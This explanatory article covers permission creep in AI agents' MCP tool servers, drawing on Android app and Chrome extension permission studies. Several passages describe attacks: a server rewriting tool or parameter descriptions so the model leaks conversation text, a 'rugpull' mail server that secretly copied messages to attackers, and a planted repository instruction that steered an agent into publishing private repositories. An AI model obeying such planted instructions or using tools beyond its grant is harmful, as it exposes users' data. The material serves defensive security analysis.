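# Permission creep in AI agents' tools, and what mobile app and browser extension permissions teach about it

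## What is permission creep in an AI agent's tools?

Permission creep is growth in software's authority beyond what anyone knowingly approved. In an AI agent, it happens through tools. An agent is a language model that pursues a task by choosing and calling tools, and a tool is a single operation, such as "search mail" or "send message". A user or an administrator decides to let the agent use a set of tools, and this decision is called a grant. The tools can change the next day, and the grant may still cover them.

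Agents get their tools from tool servers, which are programs that each offer a set of tools. A tool server may run on the user's own computer or on another company's machines, and products often call an installed one a connector or an app. Agents and tool servers communicate through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a catalogue of threats to the protocol, already calls MCP the de facto standard. The protocol's maintainers counted close to half a billion downloads a month of its main software libraries when they released the current version in July (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

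Connecting two systems used to be a job for engineers, who read the documentation on both sides and built in safeguards. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Errico, Ngiam and Sojan, 2025) points out that with MCP, end users make the connection themselves, often with a server from a community registry. So the person who grants access may well be the only one who ever looks at what was granted.

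### How a tool list reaches the model

The exchange involves a host, a client and a tool server. The host is the AI application a person uses, such as Claude Desktop or the code editor Visual Studio Code. It runs a separate client to handle the connection to each tool server. The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview*, a tutorial for developers, describes the exchange message by message.

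The client can first query the server for the features it supports. The reply may include a flag, `listChanged`, which means the server can notify the client when its tools change. The client then requests `tools/list`, and the server returns its tool definitions. Each definition has a name, a description in plain language and an input format that lists the tool's parameters. Google's *MCP Reference* for Gmail, for example, describes a tool called `create_draft`, which takes recipients, a subject and a body and returns the ID of the new draft.

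The host merges the tool definitions from all its servers into one registry and adds them to the model's context, the text the model processes before producing its next output. To use a tool, the model outputs the tool's name and arguments. The client forwards these to the server as a `tools/call` request, the server runs its code, and the host adds the result to the context.

*Tools* (2026), a page of the official Model Context Protocol specification, requires a server to return the tools currently available and allows that set to change over time. A server with the `listChanged` flag should send a notification to any client that has opened a stream to receive it. The notification indicates that the list has changed, but not which tool changed or how. The client then fetches the whole list again. It has to keep the old list and compare it with the new one to find out what changed.

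In the tutorial's sample code, when the program receives the notification, it fetches the new list and gives those tools to the model, even in the middle of a conversation, without asking anyone to approve the change. Products can add an approval step. The specification recommends that a human always be able to deny a tool call and that applications show which tools the model has. Both recommendations concern the tools as they are at the time of the call, and neither requires new approval when the list grows.

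A new tool can also arrive without any announcement. Notifications are best effort, so the tutorial advises clients to poll as well, and a tool list comes with a suggested lifetime, which is five minutes in the tutorial's example. Some clients ignore the notifications. In a thread on the forum of the code editor Cursor, *MCP: notifications/tools/list_changed not acted on mid-session*, one contributor complained that this breaks ordinary designs, such as a server that offers only a login tool until the user signs in, or one that detects the type of open project and adds tools for it. These are good reasons for a list to grow, and any rule against growth has to allow them.

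### Definition, code and credential

When a person approves a connector, the approval could cover any of three things, each of which can change without the others, though the person probably thinks of the connector as one thing.

The definition is the text that the server publishes and the model reads. The code runs when a call arrives. On a remote server, it runs on someone else's machine, where neither the user nor the client can inspect it. The credential is the token or key that the code presents to the service behind the tool, and the credential scope is what that service lets the holder do. Remote MCP servers that check credentials generally use OAuth, the standard behind the screens where a user gives an app access to an account. For servers on the user's own machine, the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) has the server take its credentials from the environment instead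 of using OAuth, which means it uses whatever key someone put in the machine's settings.

The credential for Google's Gmail tool server permits more than the server's tools do. Google's *Configure the Gmail MCP server* lists nine tools, which search, read, label and draft mail but do not send it. The same guide instructs developers to request two scopes, `gmail.readonly` and `gmail.compose`, and Google's list of Gmail scopes describes `gmail.compose` as "Manage drafts and send emails." The connector's token therefore allows sending, although a user who goes by the tool list will conclude that the connector cannot send anything. Google's engineers had little choice, since the list has no scope that allows drafting but not sending.

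If a tool's code does only what its definition describes, the tool list sets a tighter limit than the credential, because the model can call only the tools on the list. Otherwise, the code can do whatever the credential allows, regardless of the definition.

The credential also does not settle what the agent may do on a person's behalf. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources by Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), distinguishes between holding a valid token and having authority for a particular action. A user who asks for a summary of the week's mail has not asked the agent to reply to it, even if the token allows replies.

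### Five ways a mail connector can gain authority

Suppose a user approves a mail connector to search and read mail. The connector provides two tools, "search mail" and "read thread", and the user expects to be asked before the agent does anything else. The connector's authority can then grow in five ways.

The most obvious form of permission creep is a new tool. The server adds "send message" to its list, the client fetches the list, and the model can call the tool. Whether the call succeeds depends on the credential. If the token only covers `gmail.readonly`, the call fails, and the connector has to request a token with broader access. If the token already includes `gmail.compose`, the new tool works at once, without Google showing the user another consent screen.

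Anthropic's Gmail connector for its Claude models grew in roughly this way. In December 2025, Anthropic still told users in *Using the Gmail and Google Calendar Integrations* that the integrations did not support creating or modifying emails. Android Authority's *Claude can now do almost anything you want in Gmail* (2026) reported on 19 August that Claude could send them. By early December 2026, the connector's directory page, Anthropic's *Gmail*, listed 24 tools, including `send_message`, `reply`, `forward` and `create_filter`. Anthropic also warns there that it does not control which tools developers offer and cannot verify that they won't change. The change was public, and Anthropic made approval before each send the default, but the connector could still do much more than it could a year before.

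A server can also rewrite a tool's definition without adding any tools. Say "search mail" gains a parameter called "context", with the description "include the user's recent messages for better results". The model will tend to fill it in, and the server then receives parts of the conversation unrelated to mail. Shen and colleagues explain that the model decides whether and when to call a tool based on its description, and that tool and parameter descriptions are free text that the protocol does not validate. Editing that text can therefore change what the agent does without any change to the code. To catch such an edit, a client has to compare full definitions, not just tool names.

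The third way is the reverse, where the code behind a tool changes but its definition doesn't. "Read thread" still returns the thread, but now also copies it to a machine the developer chose. A read-only token doesn't prevent this, because its scope limits what the code can do inside Gmail, not what it does with the text afterwards. Comparing tool lists doesn't reveal the change either, because the list is identical to the one the user approved. Errico and colleagues describe a real server with this kind of hidden behaviour, an unofficial one for the email service Postmark that secretly sent attackers a blind copy of every message sent through it. They call it a "rugpull" when someone modifies a server after people have come to trust it.

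An agent's credential can also gain permissions, through a procedure in MCP called the step-up flow. When a call needs more than the token permits, the server refuses it and lists the scopes it requires. The client then requests a new token that covers both the scopes it requested before and the ones the server just listed, and tries again. Without the earlier scopes in the request, a client that gained permission to write files could lose its permission to read them. But including them also means that scopes accumulate. The first time our user asks for a draft, the connector's token goes from `gmail.readonly` to `gmail.readonly` plus `gmail.compose`, which also covers sending, and the flow doesn't remove the extra scope when the draft is done. The user will often see a consent screen during this process, but the protocol has no consent step for replacing a local server's key with a more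 powerful one.

A credential with broader permissions can also lengthen an agent's tool list. The Model Context Protocol specification lets a server show each caller only the tools that the caller's scopes permit, so new tools may appear as a side effect of issuing a token with broader scopes.

In the last case, the user relaxes the approval setting while the definition, code and credential stay the same. Engadget's *How to let Claude send emails for you* explains that Claude's read-only tools are set to "Always allow" by default, that tools that write or delete are set to "Needs approval", and that a user who tires of the approval requests can change this. Once the user turns off approval requests for "Send message", the agent can send emails that it could previously only propose.

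The vendor can also change which actions need approval. In late October 2026, Anthropic's help page for these connectors, *Use Google Workspace connectors*, described approval before each send as the default, without qualification. A month later, the page limited that default to use "outside Auto mode". In Auto mode, the agent can send without asking unless an automated check flags the action as risky or the user's organization requires approval. Anthropic acknowledges that the check can miss risky actions.

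### Creep, over-privilege and silent expansion

Least privilege is the principle that software should hold only the authority its task needs. Under the Model Context Protocol's rules, clients should request only the scopes their intended operations require, and Google gives Gmail developers much the same advice. A connector that only searches and reads mail should therefore have the `gmail.readonly` scope and two tools, one for searching and one for reading.

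Over-privilege is authority that software holds but does not need. It depends only on what the software holds and needs at one moment. If the mail connector asks on the first day for `gmail.modify`, a scope that covers reading, composing and sending, it is over-privileged from that day, even if the user read the consent screen carefully and agreed to it.

Permission creep, by contrast, happens over time, and it depends on whether anyone approved the added access, not on whether the task needs it. Suppose the user starts asking the agent to answer routine mail, and the connector has meanwhile acquired a "send message" tool without anyone deciding that it should. The connector is not over-privileged, because the task now needs that tool, but its permissions have still crept. The two problems also reinforce each other. A token's unused permission to send does no harm while no tool uses it, but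 it lets a "send message" tool added later work without a new consent screen.

Silent expansion is a gain in authority that triggers no new question or notice. The altered "read thread" is the clearest example. Much creep is silent, but a user who clicks through a notice about new tools without reading it hasn't knowingly approved them, so that is still creep. Silent expansion is not creep when an administrator has knowingly agreed to accept whatever tools a trusted supplier adds in future. The distinction depends on whether someone knowingly approved the expansion, and a log of clicks is poor evidence of what a person knew.

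The relaxed approval setting is the hardest of the five to classify. If a user turns off approval prompts for "send message", the result is not creep, because the user chose it. But suppose the user turns off prompts for all the connector's writing tools when the only one is "create draft". If "send message" is later added to that group, it runs without a prompt because of a choice the user made about drafts.

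### Phones and browser extensions as a precedent

Phone apps and browser extensions have posed the same problem for much longer. A person consents to third-party software once, but the developer keeps changing it, and the updates usually install automatically. Google and the other companies that run these platforms have had to decide how to handle updates that require more access than the user agreed to. They have tried several approaches on very large numbers of people, and researchers have measured the results. Nobody has yet done this for agents on a comparable scale. The comparison is weaker on enforcement. An Android app has to declare its permissions in a file, and the operating system blocks what the app has not declared. A tool definition is also a declaration, but no operating system enforces it, and the user's device cannot restrict code that runs on a remote server. Phones and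 extensions are therefore a better guide to how people respond to requests for more access, and to what developers do with updates, than to what a tool server can technically do.

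## How often do tools change after they have been approved?

In any one month, most tool servers' public entries don't change. Over a server's whole release history, though, developers rewrite or withdraw more than half of its original tools. The largest studies, all published in 2026, cover the entire official registry, but only how servers are described there. Studies of tool definitions, or of what tools return when an agent calls them, cover far fewer servers. None of the studies follows tools from the time a person approved them, so none shows how likely an approved tool is to have gained authority since.

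### What the registry records

The official MCP registry is a public list where developers publish servers and applications look up how to install or reach them. Each entry contains the server's name, a description of at most 100 characters, the packages to install and, for a remote server, the address to connect to. Entries don't include tool definitions, so a developer could add a "send message" tool to a mail server without updating its entry, or rewrite the entry when no tools have changed.

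Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, collected the whole Model Context Protocol registry as it stood in August 2026, which held 21,643 servers and 72,606 version records. Under its rules, a developer cannot edit a published record and has to submit a new version instead, so only the 8,900 servers with more than one version could show a change. For these, Kraishan compared the description, packages and remote address in each record with those in the next.

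Of the 8,900 servers, 51.1% changed at least one of the three, or 21% of all servers in the registry. Kraishan classes 40.6% of the 8,900 as having changed silently, meaning that the identifiers stayed the same while the text or the destination changed. This category is broader than silent expansion because it doesn't require any gain in authority. Any rewritten description counts, and 3,242 servers had one, about nine in ten of those with a silent change. Much of the 40.6% consists of reworded one-line descriptions.

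A smaller group, 370 servers or 4.2%, kept their name but moved their remote address to a different host. These changes matter more because a client that looks up the name will now send its calls to a different machine. According to *Remote servers*, a page of the Model Context Protocol registry's documentation, the registry checks that a publisher controls the server's name but not that they control the address. Kraishan thinks most of these moves are "surely routine migrations", but points out that neither the registry nor a client can tell a migration from a takeover.

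Kraishan also scanned the source code of 14,353 servers for patterns that suggest a security weakness. Servers with a silent change had 2.96 times the odds of a high-severity finding, where the odds are the number of servers with such a finding divided by the number without. But only 56% of the 294 findings that Kraishan checked by hand were real. That share ranged from 17% for command injection, where outside input can run as a command on the server, to 93% for dependencies without a fixed version. It was 71% for servers open to the network without authentication, which account for most of the high-severity findings.

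The odds ratio was calculated from the uncorrected findings and is not adjusted for project size, although the scanner flagged larger codebases more often. Kraishan's explanation is that loosely run projects tend to have both unstable entries and weak security. That seems plausible, and a changing entry would then be a warning sign about the developer's habits rather than evidence that the change itself did harm.

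Registry-wide percentages also give every entry equal weight, however few people use it. The median server in Kraishan's census had one star on GitHub, the site where most of these developers publish their code. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, picked 400 locally run servers from the registry at random, and only 195 of them ran.

### The compounding error

*Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) measured the chance that a server's entry changes within 30 days. Kraishan's figures, which cover up to eleven months of history, don't give a monthly chance. Bharti, who also runs a commercial scanner for MCP servers, reconstructed 120 snapshots of the same registry over 89 days, from the end of April to late July 2026, and checked each server's entry for a change in any field. On average, 11.9% of the entries listed at the start of a 30-day period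 changed during it. Three non-overlapping periods gave 11.4%, 11.9% and 12.3%. Changes to the description alone were rarer, at 3.3%.

Extrapolating from the daily rate overestimates how many entries change over a month or more. On a median day, 1.465% of entries changed. If every entry had that chance of changing each day, 35.8% would have changed within 30 days (1 − 0.98535^30). That is three times the actual share, and the error grows over longer periods.

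| Period | Predicted by compounding | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 35.8% | 11.9% |
| 60 days | 58.7% | 16.3% |
| 89 days | 73.1% | 19.1% |

Some registry entries change much more often than others. On a typical day, about 15 of every 1,000 entries change. If those 15 were picked at random each day, about 358 different entries would have changed after a month. If they were the same 15 every day, the total would still be 15. The actual total is about 119, because a small group of servers changes repeatedly. New entries also widen the gap between 358 and 119, because they change more often than old ones and count towards the daily rate even if they joined the registry after the 30-day period began.

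In Bharti's data, 75.2% of the 18,748 servers with enough observations never changed their entry during the 89 days. The rest made 15,805 changes in total, and the most active 5% of all servers made 61% of the changes.

Rechecking only that 5% would have missed most of the servers that changed later. Bharti ranked servers by their changes in the first 44 or 60 days, then counted what a recheck of the top 5% would have caught in the remaining time. It would have caught 47% of the later changes, but many of those came from the same few servers. It would have caught only 26% to 29% of the already listed servers that went on to change. Between 43% and 51% of the servers that changed had joined the registry after the ranking, so they had no history to rank. Including them lowers the share caught to between 13% and 17%.

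The ranking does even worse on descriptions, where rechecking the top 5% catches about a fifth of the already listed servers that later rewrite theirs. A past rewrite makes another more likely, but after 44 days only 5% of servers had ever rewritten their description, so the ranking soon runs out of useful information. Watching only the connectors with a record of frequent changes has the same problem, because it will miss most of the servers that change next.

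Changes also come early in a server's life. Among servers that Bharti could follow from their first week to their tenth, the rate fell from 20.2 to 6.9 changes per 1,000 servers per day. Among the servers that changed in Kraishan's census, the median first change came on the day of publication. A developer who corrects a new entry within hours has probably done so before many people install the server, so Kraishan goes too far in inferring that a user's review at installation is typically out of date the same day.

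### Changes to the tools themselves

In Bharti's registry data, the descriptions of 861 servers say how many tools the server has. Developers raised that number 248 times and lowered it 17 times, and one server's stated count went from 8 to 27 in a single day. This is only indirect evidence that the tools changed, because the counts are developers' own claims and Bharti did not check them against the real tool lists.

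*MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) traced 9,273 versions of 515 servers on npm, the main public library of JavaScript packages. By the latest version, developers had modified 32.5% of the tools that a server started with and withdrawn another 22.1%, so 54.6% no longer existed in their original form. The average number of tools, the number of parameters and the length of the descriptions all trended upwards from release to release.

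Liu and colleagues' 54.6% is not comparable with Bharti's 11.9%. It covers a server's entire history, divided by release order instead of by date, so it gives no monthly rate. It also counts a reworded description as a modification, and on npm the most common changes were reworded descriptions and added tools. The sample excludes servers that the researchers could not run. Agents also lose tools. On the hosting platform Smithery, the share of 1,869 remote servers that worked fell from 72.7% to 52.0% in twelve weeks.

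Rewording a tool can change an agent's results even when nobody means any harm. Liu and colleagues had a language model make the kinds of edits to real servers that they had seen developers make, and gave agents the same tasks before and after the edits. One task was to find morning trains from Beijing to Shanghai. The original tool returned trains between the two cities. After an edit to a parameter's description suggested looking up station codes first, the agent searched between only one pair of stations and missed the other trains.

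None of this shows how often a change gives an agent more authority. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026) come closest to an answer in *SchemaCaps*. They installed 604 releases of 39 servers, published between January 2025 and September 2026, and requested the tool list from each release. From one release to the next, developers added 907 tools, changed the input format of existing tools 1,197 times, and changed only a tool's description or title 807 times. New tools were 31% of these changes.

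A changed input format can also extend what a tool does. In 580 of the 1,197 cases, the update was backward compatible, meaning every old call still worked. Of these 580 updates, 412 let the agent send something that the tool would previously have rejected or had no defined place for, though a developer would normally consider a backward-compatible update safe. An extra setting for the number of results gives the agent no real power, so Ameur and colleagues looked for arguments that decide what a tool acts on, where data goes, whose account it uses or how it runs. At least 76 of the changes added or widened such an argument.

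In one of these, Desktop Commander, a server with a tool for running commands, began to let the agent choose the shell, the program that interprets a command. A rule that blocks dangerous commands in one shell may not block them in a different shell. In another case, the Firecrawl server added an argument named `webhookUrl`, which the agent can use to direct data to an address it chooses.

Android apps have to declare the permissions they want, so new ones are easy to count, but for tools someone has to judge what each argument does. Two authors labelled 176 arguments separately and agreed on 84% of them, and a third settled the rest. The sample consists of official reference servers and the most downloaded npm servers, so the counts show that such changes happen in widely used software, but not how common they are in general. Most of the 76 come from just two servers, one of which added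 two file-path arguments to 37 tools.

### The same version can behave differently

A tool can also change while its definition and version number stay the same. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *ProbeID* while developing a way to verify a tool by its responses. They recorded how 59 read-only tools on 16 servers answered a fixed set of calls, and later repeated those calls. Because some tools give varying answers anyway, they made each call three times at the start and counted only differences larger than that tool's normal variation.

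After 24 hours, four tools had changed. Three report the weather or air quality, so their answers should change. The fourth recommends documentation pages for Amazon's cloud service. Its answers drifted further from the originals over the following weeks and by day 55 had reached the maximum difference on the researchers' scale, although the server's version number had not changed. Chen and colleagues trace the drift to the online service behind the tool but could not identify the cause.

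After 22 days, the same four tools still differed, and so did three more. In the meantime, the researchers had reinstalled some of the servers at the same version numbers. Those servers rely on a shared toolkit that accepts a wide range of versions of an input-checking library. The reinstallation apparently brought in a different version of that library, and the tools' error messages changed. Pinning a server's version number therefore doesn't guarantee the same behaviour, because the number doesn't cover the libraries the server depends on or the online services the tool calls. After further replays up to day 77, the total was still seven of 59.

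This method detects only changes that show up in a response. It would miss the mail connector's altered "read thread", which still returns the right messages. Chen and colleagues also had good reason to avoid calling tools that write, send or delete, but this excludes the tools whose changes could do the most damage. Of the 35 tools whose answers did not vary at the start, ten returned only error messages, and getting the same error each time is weak evidence that a tool's behaviour is stable.

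### How much of the change is maintenance?

These studies don't separate maintenance from other changes, so the overall percentage of changes that are maintenance is unknown. When researchers did look for a cause, they mostly found an ordinary one. Six of the seven changed tools in Chen and colleagues' experiment have a mundane explanation, and the researchers found no evidence of malice in any of them. Kraishan judges that most host moves are routine, but nobody investigated the 370 cases.

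Research on agent skills suggests a similar pattern. A skill is a folder of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. *How Agent Skills Evolve* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) studied 84,200 skills on GitHub and 750,898 edits to them, using a language model to label the reasons for the edits. Most edits were improvements, especially to what a skill does and how easily an agent finds it. As in the registry, a small group of skills accounted for much of the activity. Skills are not tools, but developers probably maintain both in many of the same ways.

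Routine maintenance can still cause permission creep, because an honest developer who adds "send message" gives the agent the same new power as a dishonest one. But the evidence doesn't support reading any of these percentages as a rate of attacks. The closest thing to a count of attacks is Kraishan's search for tool descriptions with hidden instructions to the model, which found none among the 14,353 scanned servers. However, the scanner recovered tool definitions from only 4,238 code repositories, would miss disguised instructions, and examined the code at a single moment. It also looked for suspicious text, which an attacker may not need. The unofficial Postmark server, for example, did harm through its code.

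## How much unneeded authority do apps and agents hold?

In 2010, about a third of popular Android apps requested permissions that their code could not use, though usually only one. In 2019, more than half of the browser extensions in Chrome's store requested at least one such permission. Tool servers are harder to measure this way, because a general-purpose server has code for nearly everything its token allows. A common type of GitHub token gives an agent about 40 tools for a task that needs two.

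Estimates of unneeded authority compare the permissions a program requests with some standard of what it needs, and the result depends on the standard. Suppose a mail connector requests permission to read, draft and send mail, but its code can only search, read and draft. Only the permission to send is excess if the standard is what the code can do. If the standard is actual use, and the connector has only searched and read mail in the past month, the permission to draft is excess too. If the standard is the user's task, and the user only wanted a summary of one thread, access to any other mail is also excess.

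Some of these comparisons are also harder to make than others. A program can analyse code without running it, but recording actual use takes time, and a person has to judge what a task needs. The result depends too on how finely the platform divides its permissions. A connector that only writes drafts still uses `gmail.compose`, which also allows sending, so a count of unused scopes would miss that unneeded authority.

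### How Felt and colleagues tested Android apps

Felt, Chin and colleagues (2011), in *Android Permissions Demystified*, compared the permissions apps requested with those their code could use. They first had to find out which system calls, such as the one that sends a text message, require which permissions. Google's documentation specified this for only 78 calls, and it was wrong about six of those.

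The researchers therefore worked out the rules by experiment. They modified Android 2.2 to log every permission check, then ran automatically generated tests on its 16,732 functions. An existing test generator, Randoop, covered 60% of them by using the results of earlier calls as inputs for later ones. For functions that needed particular inputs or had to run in a particular order, the researchers wrote a second generator whose tests they could edit by hand, which raised the coverage to 85%. They also ran tests with and without a given permission, and concluded that a call needed the permission if it failed without it and worked with it. The resulting map contained 1,259 calls that check permissions, 16 times as many as the documentation listed.

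Their analysis tool, Stowaway, examines an app's code without running it and looks up its system calls, data requests and messages to other apps in this map. This gives the largest set of permissions the app could need, and Stowaway reports any others the app requests as unnecessary. It misses some unnecessary permissions because it counts calls in code that never runs. It can also report a needed permission as unnecessary if it misses calls made through reflection, a Java feature that lets a program choose a function while running.

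Felt and colleagues tested 940 apps, nearly all from the lists of the most popular ones in October 2010. Stowaway flagged 35.8% of 900 of these apps as over-privileged, and 32.7% of the 795 in which it could account for every use of reflection. For the 40 apps outside the group of 900, the researchers checked each warning by hand and found that 17 of the 18 apps Stowaway had flagged were over-privileged. Three of its 42 warnings about individual permissions (7%) were wrong, and correcting for that error rate lowers the 32.7% to about 30%.

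Most over-privileged apps requested only a few permissions they didn't need. Of these apps, 56% requested one unnecessary permission, and 94% requested four or fewer. Felt and colleagues concluded that developers were generally trying to follow least privilege but getting it wrong, and many of the mistakes they found support this. For example, an app that opens the phone's own camera app to take a picture doesn't need the camera permission, because the camera app already has it. Of the apps that requested the camera permission unnecessarily, 81% took pictures this way. Developers also confused permissions with similar names, copied wrong advice from message boards and forgot to remove permissions they had used for testing.

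About 9% of the over-privileged apps requested permissions that Android reserves for software from the device's manufacturer. Android silently refuses these requests, but a study that looks only at requests will still count them as over-privilege.

### Excess builds up over time

*Permission Evolution in the Android Ecosystem* (Wei, Gomez and colleagues, 2012) tracked 237 popular apps through 1,703 versions over at least three years. Developers added permissions 857 times and removed them 183 times. Changes to Android explained only 14 of the additions, so nearly all the growth came from developers' own decisions. Of the updates that increased an app's permissions, 66% added at least one that Android classed as "dangerous", a label for access to private data or potentially harmful functions.

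The researchers ran Stowaway on every version and found that 25.2% of the apps were over-privileged throughout, 19.6% became over-privileged as they added permissions, and 11.6% stopped being over-privileged. The sample contains only apps that lasted at least three years and kept releasing new versions, so it doesn't represent the whole store. But permissions also grew in other apps. Taylor and Martinovic (2016) took quarterly snapshots of Google's app store over a year and found that 13.8% of updated apps requested additional dangerous permissions every three months.

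The 19.6% may be too high, because Stowaway's published map covers Android 2.2 and Wei and colleagues also applied the tool to apps from later years. NFC, the permission for short-range wireless communication, was among those that apps most often added when they became over-privileged, but Android only introduced it in version 2.3. If the researchers did not update the map, Stowaway would have reported NFC as unnecessary even in apps that used it.

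The same problem affects later studies. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Runtime Permission Issues in Android Apps*, noted that Android's documentation still had no ready-made list of which calls need which dangerous permissions, and that the requirements kept changing, with 22 changes between Android 6.0 and 7.0 alone. Calciati (2017), in *How do Apps Evolve in Their Permission Requests?*, examined more than 14,000 releases of 227 apps and also found that apps tend to request more permissions over time. However, Calciati warned that incomplete information may bias popular tools' reports of over-privilege.

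### Browser extensions

Extensions for Google's Chrome browser list their permissions in a file called a manifest. In *Are chrome extensions compliant with the spirit of least privilege?*, Picazo-Sanchez, Ortiz-Martin and colleagues (2022) downloaded 136,018 extensions in December 2019 and compared each one's manifest with the restricted browser functions in its code. To find out which functions a permission unlocks, they generated test extensions with different combinations of permissions and tried the functions in each one.

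Only 37.8% of the browser extensions requested exactly the permissions their code used. Some of the other 62.2% requested too few permissions. Across all the extensions in the study, which also covered Chrome apps, 8.5% called functions they had no permission to use. Even if all of these were browser extensions, more than half of the browser extensions would still have requested too many permissions.

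The 37.8% is a rough figure. Some Chrome permissions, such as the one that starts the browser when the user logs in, don't correspond to any function that a code search could find. The count also includes optional permissions, which an extension declares in advance but has to request later, so an extension may not yet hold an optional permission that it doesn't use.

The Android figure is also only loosely comparable, because Felt and colleagues studied mostly popular apps, whereas Picazo-Sanchez and colleagues studied nearly a whole store, including extensions that hardly anyone uses. The difference between a third of apps and more than half of extensions therefore doesn't show that extension developers were more careless.

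### A GitHub token and a two-tool task

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) uses GitHub's own tool server to show how much authority an agent can hold beyond its task. In the paper's example, a user connects a coding agent to the server with a classic personal access token, an older type of GitHub key, and gives the token the broad scope `repo`. The agent then has about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, and can use them in every repository (code project) that the user can access.

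The user asks for a summary of the open issues in one repository. Issues are the bug reports and requests that people post about a project. This task needs two tools, both of which only read, in that one repository. How much of the token's authority is excess depends on the comparison:

| Compared with | What counts as needed | What counts as excess |
|---|---|---|
| What the server's code can use | About 40 tools, in every repository | Only powers for which the server has no tool |
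| What the agent used | Two tools, if it chose well | About 38 tools |
| What the task needed | Two tools, in one repository | About 38 tools, and all access to other repositories |

The token has almost no excess permissions by Stowaway's standard, because the server contains code that uses it. That standard works reasonably well for an app with a fixed purpose, but a general-purpose tool server can use almost any permission, so the result is a very poor measure of an agent's over-privilege.

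Counting tools also understates the excess, because it ignores how many repositories each tool can reach. In Parkinson and colleagues' worked example, the user works with 50 repositories. If every tool could act on every repository, there would be 2,000 combinations of tool and repository, and the task would need only two. The true total is somewhat lower, since some tools don't act on repositories, but access to repositories outside the task is clearly a large part of the excess.

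Unneeded authority also makes attacks possible. Parkinson and colleagues cite a reported case in which a malicious instruction in a public repository could steer an agent into reading the user's private repositories and publishing what it found. They note that a fine-grained token, GitHub's newer type, would have prevented this if the user had restricted it to reading the one repository. But that token would not be enough if the user's next task were to fix a failing build, which requires writing code. A user who doesn't want to replace the token for every task has a practical reason to choose a broad one.

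A record of what an agent did is not a reliable measure of the authority it needed, because agents often choose a more powerful tool when a weaker one would do.

### Tool servers, cloud accounts and workflows

Detecting what a tool server can do is easier than deciding whether it should be able to do it. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, 2026) describes mcp-sec-audit, a program that looks for risky capabilities such as running commands, writing files and connecting to the network. It searches a server's Python code and tool descriptions for keywords that suggest these capabilities. It can also run the server in an isolated environment, send it hostile inputs and record what it does.

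The program detected at least one capability in 367 (74.7%) of the benchmark's 491 attack samples, which were based on 45 real servers. The researchers also tried it on nine servers that other developers had deliberately made vulnerable. The keyword search flagged the two written in Python but missed the seven written in JavaScript, a language it doesn't support. The test that ran the servers flagged all nine.

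The second result is weaker than it looks. Five of the seven JavaScript servers received the same risk score, 60.7, although their flaws ranged from outdated packages to malicious tools. The score may therefore reflect something the servers share, such as how they start up, rather than their individual flaws. The test included no harmless servers, so it doesn't show how often the program raises false alarms.

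mcp-sec-audit flags a server's ability to write files even when the server's purpose, such as editing files, requires it. It therefore doesn't measure over-privilege, despite the paper's title. The 74.7% is a detection rate on a set of attacks, not the share of tool servers that hold too much authority.

Estimates of unused permissions are higher for the services that agents connect to. Parkinson and colleagues cite an analysis in which the accounts of people and software used only 1% of their cloud permissions. The figure comes from Microsoft's 2023 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report, which Joy Chik of Microsoft described in a March 2023 blog post about new features in the company's identity products. Microsoft sells tools for managing such permissions, so it has a commercial interest in reporting a high level of unused permissions.

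In a study presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2022, Igibek Koishybayev and colleagues found that 99.8% of 447,000 GitHub workflows had more permissions than they needed. A workflow is an automated job, such as testing code whenever a developer changes it. A share so close to 100% probably reflects a common default setting more than hundreds of thousands of separate decisions. If so, changing the default would do more good than teaching each developer about least privilege.

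The 1% is the share of their authority that the accounts used, while the 99.8% is the share of workflows with any excess authority, however small. Such measures can differ widely. A third of the Android apps were over-privileged, but most of those had only one permission they didn't need.

### Does unused mean unneeded?

A permission can go unused for a long time and still be necessary. Someone may need to restore a backup only once a year, for example. If that is equally likely to happen on any day, a 90-day log will miss it about three times in four (275 ÷ 365). An administrator who removes every permission unused in such a log will eventually remove one that somebody needs.

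Running software in a test doesn't solve this, because a test reaches only part of the software. In *What did Really Change with the new Release of the App?*, Calciati, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2018) recorded the network traffic of Android apps by running each release three times for five minutes with a program that produced random taps and other input. The runs reached about 20% of an app's screens on average.

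Developers may also request a permission before they need it. In 2011, Android did not automatically install updates that requested more permissions, which Felt and colleagues point out gave developers a reason to request unnecessary permissions from the start. A developer who planned to add a location feature the following year could request location access immediately and avoid interrupting users later. Calciati's finding that many newly requested permissions are unused at first fits this explanation, but also fits simple mistakes.

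Calciati and colleagues studied 14,880 releases of 235 apps. They found that most calls that need a dangerous permission were added after the release that first requested that permission. They also found 202 new data flows, which are paths through which an app could send information to the internet. For 84% of these, the app already had the permission it needed, and about one in six appeared without any change to the app's screen layout.

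This doesn't prove that developers had stockpiled the permissions, since an app may have used location for a map from the beginning and only later started sending it to a server. The effect on the user is much the same either way, because the app does something new with private data and Android doesn't ask again. Android's permission groups could have a similar effect, since approving one permission sometimes also granted related ones.

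Early requests also make trends in over-privilege hard to interpret. When an app starts using a permission that it requested long ago, Stowaway no longer counts the permission as excess. Some of the 11.6% of apps that improved in Wei and colleagues' study may have improved this way, although others did drop permissions. An app can therefore look less over-privileged just as it starts using a permission that the user granted before any feature needed it.

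An app can use a permission without needing it. *You Are (not) Who Your Peers Are* (Mallojula, Ahmad and colleagues, 2021) reports that app stores and security scanners check whether the permissions an app requests are consistent with those it uses. An app that reads the phone's identity number for an advertising library passes this check, even if nothing the user wants from the app depends on that number.

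Logs of unused permissions are still useful for deciding what to review. Parkinson and colleagues propose that when an agent hasn't used a permission for a set period, its owner should be asked whether to remove it. When an agent repeatedly requests the same extra permission, the owner should also decide whether to make it permanent, because frequent use shows that the agent needs the permission for its work but not that the agent can safely hold it all the time.

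## What did Android learn from asking at installation and then at first use?

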